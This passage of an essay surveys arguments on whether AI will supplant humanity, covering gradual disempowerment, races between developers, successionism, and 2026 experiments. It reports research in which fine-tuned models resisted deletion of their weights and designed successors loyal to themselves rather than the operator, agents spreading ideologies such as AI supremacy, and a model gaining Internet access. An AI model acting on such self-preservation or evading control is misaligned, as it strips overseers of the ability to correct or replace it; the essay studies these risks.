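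The two sides do agree that if AIs "go feral", in Boudry and Friederich's phrase, and reproduce without human supervision, selection could favour those that resist being switched off. The same condition applies to Truong's Successor, because code is domesticated as long as programmers choose which of it survives, however large the network becomes.

Of the arguments so far, Hendrycks's has the most in common with Truong's. Both involve a population with no central designer, ideas and code that spread by copying, and harm without malice. Hendrycks also considers a gradual spread of many AIs more likely than one machine taking over almost overnight. But his AIs are agents with separate identities and a capacity to deceive, whereas Truong's Successor is the system as a whole. Hendrycks also thinks better design and institutions could counteract the selection.

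### Losing the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any hostile agent, even if every AI did what its owner asked. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every known society.

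In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and payment for labour about 60 per cent. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mostly by doing work that firms need. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their main source of influence over what firms produce. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and workers stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy appears very wealthy.

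Their account of culture treats beliefs and practices as memes without calling them memes. So far, every one has needed human hosts. An ideology could do terrible harm, but one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AIs write, pass on and select ideas for other AIs, that limit no longer holds.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an emotional and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was slight, but the case shows a pattern of behaviour passing between machines through what people wrote about it. This pattern still needed people to spread it.

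States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by AI. Automating the police would also remove the officers who might refuse an order. Norway is one exception to the oil comparison, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Established institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of government revenue, although Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff it.

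Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with the obvious remedy of using one system to correct another. They argue that taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, for instance, would move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would become dependent on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them.

The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is the closest match to Truong's thesis in the later literature. It strengthens the thesis at its weakest point, the period when people could still stop sustaining the network. It explains that people might not stop because, with each task they hand over, the network depends on them less and they lose some of the wages, votes or bargaining power they could have used to reverse course.

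Truong expects a new form of life and intelligence to take humanity's place. Kulveit and colleagues define their outcome by what people lose. The systems that displace people are familiar ones, such as firms, markets and governments, which no longer need them as staff or customers. Extinction could follow, but their argument doesn't require these systems to merge into one successor.

A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), finds that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is vulnerable because mass unemployment or political breakdown could disrupt the investment, power supplies and chip factories on which the progress depends, long before machines could run these for themselves.

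### Experiments on spreading ideas and successor models

In 2026 researchers began to test small parts of both routes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether an idea can spread through a group of AI agents by persuasion. They gave six agents a shared programming project and let each run for 30 turns. One agent began committed to an ideology and could only send messages to the others. They counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the ideology in the notes it kept for its own later use.

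The experiments covered two mostly harmless causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of a particular country and AI supremacy. The harmless causes generally spread better. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 set up a project to preserve whale sounds. The same model resisted AI supremacy, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible. Few ideas spread when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

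This supports one element of the emergent route, since ideas passed from machine to machine without a human host, and some spread better than others. It also shows how easily people can still interfere. The researchers had selected the ideas for their ability to spread, so the experiment doesn't show how often such ideas would arise unaided. Six agents distracted from their programming are far from a culture that can sustain itself, and Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited.

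Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied something closer to Bostrom's agent. They asked what happens when a language model learns a particular answer to what "I" refers to. They took five models with public weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained a separate version of each model for each of five answers: "I" am my weights, this running process, my family of models, my goal, or my preferences. Each answer had 1,200 short training dialogues, filtered to exclude any wish, intention or value judgment. They then gave the 25 versions hypothetical choices, taking 64 samples for each scenario.

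The versions became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Yet they readily accepted a shutdown if an identical copy would carry on. Versions that identified with a goal approved such a replacement 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. That fits Bostrom's suggestion that software agents may care little about any particular copy of themselves.

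In another scenario, the model had developed a more capable successor on an operator's instruction. The model could make the successor a continuation of itself or its own subordinate, or have it follow the operator.

| What "I" refers to | Continuation of the model | Subordinate to the model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
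| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

When asked to set the mix of training examples for a successor, the versions gave extra weight to their own self-conception in 67 to 88 per cent of responses. Nobody had trained them to do this. Bostrom derives self-preservation from having a goal, but here a tendency towards it followed from just a description of what the model is. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that training can produce aims its designers didn't choose. It also partly resembles Truong's picture, because the models often favoured a line of descent rather than a single machine.

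These were answers to multiple-choice questions, however. No model had access to its own weights or built anything, and Hao and Ho didn't test whether the models would act on their preferences. The original models almost always left decisions about the successor to the operator. The successor was the next model in a series, due to take over an older model's work.

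## Is the succession inevitable, and would it be a loss?

An operator who decides what a successor model will be like can also decide not to have one. Truong thinks humanity as a whole has no such option. But people who call the succession inevitable may mean any of three things:

1. Succession is likely if nobody does anything about it.
2. No single person, company or government can stop it.
3. Nothing anyone does can stop it, even if everyone acts together.

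Only the last of these is fatalism, and the other two don't imply it. No single voter decides a national election, but the voters together do.

Truong's argument supports the claim that no single actor can stop the succession, since a network without a centre has nobody who could switch it off. It also gives some support to the claim that the succession is likely, if the network eventually learns to maintain itself. To show that the succession is inevitable, the argument would also have to show that people cannot coordinate at any point before the network can do without them.

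After that moment fatalism might well be true, because people would have nothing left to withhold. The anthropologist Jorion, in *Humanism and its Discontents. The Rise of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, describes a fatalist who mourns humanity in advance, believing that humanity sealed its fate when it began burning fossil fuels on a massive scale in the late 18th century. Even on this view, people could once have chosen differently. If an outcome becomes unavoidable only after a certain point, that is a reason to act before then.

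Many alignment researchers accept that humans will probably lose control if developers carry on as they are, and that no single company or country can prevent this. But they can't consistently be fatalists, since they are working to change the outcome. Neither can people who want a ban, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for an international one because a single country's would not be enough. Others are halfway to fatalism. They think superintelligence will certainly arrive but people can still determine how it behaves.

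### From competition to inevitability

Most arguments for inevitability rely on competition. Suppose two developers each choose to restrain themselves or to race, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for them.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how competent people can bring about something none of them wants.

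But the result depends on the numbers. Racing gains a developer exactly 1 whether or not the other races, so an enforced penalty above 1 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 2, a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get from restraint, and one that races against another racer gets –1 instead of 0. Both therefore restrain. If inspectors miss some violations, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 1. If they catch one violation in four, the penalty must be above 4, which is a lone racer's entire payoff.

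The payoffs also depend on what developers believe. A payoff of 4 makes sense only if winning the race is good for the winner, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the winner dies with everyone else. A developer who is half persuaded might value racing alone at 2. Restraint is then better than racing if the rival restrains (3 against 2), though racing is still better if the rival races (1 against 0). If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 – p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one half.

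In this version of the game, fatalism can be self-fulfilling. With the same payoffs, two developers will both race if each expects the other to race, and both hold back if each expects restraint. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The ways of losing control it lists include giving up after the first failed goal, which can happen without any AI.

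A fatalist can reply that nobody will achieve such enforcement, or that it won't last. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued along these lines in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or consensus directs the world as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable.

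His point about government matters most, because a penalty works only if someone can impose it on everybody. Enforcement may also get harder. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, it will fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years, and inspectors who once watched a few large data centres will have to find much smaller ones. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50.

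This is a serious reason to think succession is hard to prevent, but it doesn't show that succession is inevitable. If the ban had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and those odds depend partly on what governments do. International agreements have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out costly, and nearly all countries joined. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. AI looks harder to restrict than ozone-depleting chemicals, because industry could find substitutes for the chemicals, but there is no obvious substitute for being first to superintelligence.

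The game has two players, but Truong's network has millions of participants, and a penalty would have to reach all of them. That was a reasonable objection to regulating the Internet of 2001, but the most advanced AI is much more concentrated. Meta alone expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, mainly for AI infrastructure (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Few organisations can afford that, and a government can find their data centres.

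### Evidence of restraint in 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the Internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So a leading developer can stop, at least briefly, without waiting for its competitors. But OpenAI itself decided when to end the pause, which lasted less than two weeks, and a company can stop for that long while still racing its competitors.

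Several competing companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is some evidence that rivals can agree on common procedures, and auditors could make it more likely that someone notices dangerous conduct. However, the commitments are voluntary, and even perfect detection changes nothing in the game if the penalty is zero. It is also too early to say how well the companies will comply, since the deadline hasn't passed.

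A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would add legal force. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that another member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has supported it. The bill isn't law, and even if Congress passed it, developers outside American jurisdiction would still gain by racing unless their own governments acted too.

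International agreement has made less progress. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in October that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. This is only a US proposal, and the system would not penalise anyone, but two governments that had learned to share information about accidents might find it easier to verify a stricter agreement later.

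By early December 2026, no government had imposed the kind of penalty the game requires. A fatalist can fairly count this as a successful prediction, but most of these efforts were less than three months old, and arms control agreements have usually taken years to negotiate.

### The case for AI heirs, and the replies

Whether the succession can be stopped is a separate question from whether anyone should want to stop it. Successionism, the subject of a 2026 article by the journalist Sigal Samuel, is the view that replacement of humanity by AI would be acceptable or good, at least under some conditions. A fatalist, who thinks replacement is certain, can still think it would be terrible, and a successionist can think that people could prevent it but shouldn't.

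In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, Sutton argued that the succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it, not fear it. Like Moravec, who welcomed robots as offspring, he sees advanced AIs as products of humanity whose achievements we could take pride in. He also asks why we would want to keep beings greater than ourselves subservient. In his account of cosmic history, the universe produced stars, then living things that replicate, and is now producing things designed by minds. He thinks humans should be proud to have started this stage.

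Even if the successors were inevitable, that would not be a reason to welcome them, just as the inevitability of death is not a reason to stop treating diseases. The comparison with children is more persuasive, because most parents hope their children will surpass them and don't regard the death of their own generation as the end of everything they valued. But children don't usually displace their parents by force, or take their homes while they still need them. And someone who objects to keeping a superior being in servitude has a reason not to build one, which would also prevent it from replacing humans.

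Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, sets conditions for a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. Above all, the successor must be conscious, so that its existence is worth something to itself, and able to sustain and extend itself, so that life goes on developing new abilities. These conditions rule out an unconscious machine that fills the galaxy with calculations. Faggella is also wary of the present race between AI companies, because the winner could easily fail to meet them.

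It is hard to tell whether a machine meets the first condition. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and a model trained on human writing will have learned how people describe their feelings whether or not it has any. A successionist can answer that certainty isn't necessary. Suppose the heirs' civilisation would be worth ten times as much as ours if they were conscious, and nothing if they weren't. Replacement would then have the higher expected value if the probability of consciousness exceeded 10 per cent. But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Humanity could spend a century studying consciousness and then decide, whereas if it hands over to unconscious machines, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

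Proof that a successor was conscious wouldn't show that people had consented to being replaced. Faggella's definition refers to what "you" would prefer, but one person's preference for a successor doesn't entitle him to replace eight billion others. The lack of consent is a much stronger objection to a rapid takeover that kills or dispossesses people alive today than to a change over many centuries in which people freely have fewer children. In the gradual case, no one's rights are violated, because no generation has a right to be succeeded by others like itself.

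In his catalogue of responses to extinction, Jorion separates passing our legacy to self-replicating intelligent machines from uploading ourselves, because uploaders want to continue their own existence and people with machine heirs accept that theirs will end. He is concerned mainly with environmental collapse, which might make the Earth unlivable for humans whatever happens in AI. Machines that inherited such a planet would take nothing from anybody, and it would be odd to prefer that nothing intelligent survived. Approving of machines as heirs is a much larger commitment if they cause the extinction themselves.

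People could also survive in comfort and still lose something. Chin and colleagues argue that control includes choosing one's goals as well as achieving them. In this sense, people would have lost control if machines gave them everything they wanted but also decided what they would want. Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. Losing control therefore doesn't guarantee an heir, worthy or not.

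Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends self-determination on similar grounds. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compares handing over control to accepting autocracy. Even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, he argues, that would not justify giving up self-government. He distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it carry out a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear in principle, but gradual disempowerment could erode it in practice. For example, an official who approves an AI's recommendation because she can no longer follow the reasoning has delegated a task, but she has also, to some extent, stopped governing.

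### Wang's rejection of a handover

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He wrote this after a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lichtenberg recounts that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better AI without limits.

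Wang also attacked fatalism. He called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only remaining problem, a view that is halfway to fatalism. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, and he called for technology that gives all humans more agency. After critics reacted with alarm, he repeated that "this path is not inevitable". According to Castro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

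As evidence that companies can choose differently, Wang cited Meta's decision to delay the launch of its Muse model for months. He also said that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to self-improving AI. The delay was a real sacrifice and lasted much longer than OpenAI's pause. But Meta also raised the lower end of its planned spending for 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. A company that invests on this scale may sincerely dislike the race and still take part in it, as the game would predict. Amodei has complained that rivals talk about human control without substantially changing what they build, although his own company is open to the same suspicion.

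Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts the premise. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, sets Wang's post beside LeCun's joke that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). The joke may not have been a reply to Wang, since the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) presents Elon Musk as the target. LeCun had said in October that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

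Driving is a better test of whether machines could succeed us than of whether they are superintelligent. An AI that can't cope with the physical world still needs people to maintain it. But most people define superintelligence by intellectual tasks, and an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still drive badly.

The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan goes further and calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). He blames the excitement partly on naive young employees who don't do real engineering. That may explain why they talk as they do, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and Wang runs one of the largest AI programmes in the world. Jordan also gave the interview before the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. If he and LeCun are right about extinction, the succession isn't coming even if nobody tries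 to prevent it, so fatalism is wrong for a simpler reason than the one Wang gives.

Truong shares Sutton's belief that the succession is unstoppable, but this doesn't make him a successionist. A fatalist could mourn humanity, as Jorion describes, or be glad that something will carry on after it. It is also unclear whether the Successor would be worthy by Faggella's standards. It would have to sustain and extend itself to replace us, but it need not be conscious. Faggella's conditions are also of little practical use here, because they are meant for builders who could decide to wait. In Truong's account, nobody sets out to build the Successor, so nobody can check beforehand whether it deserves to exist or ask for anyone's consent.
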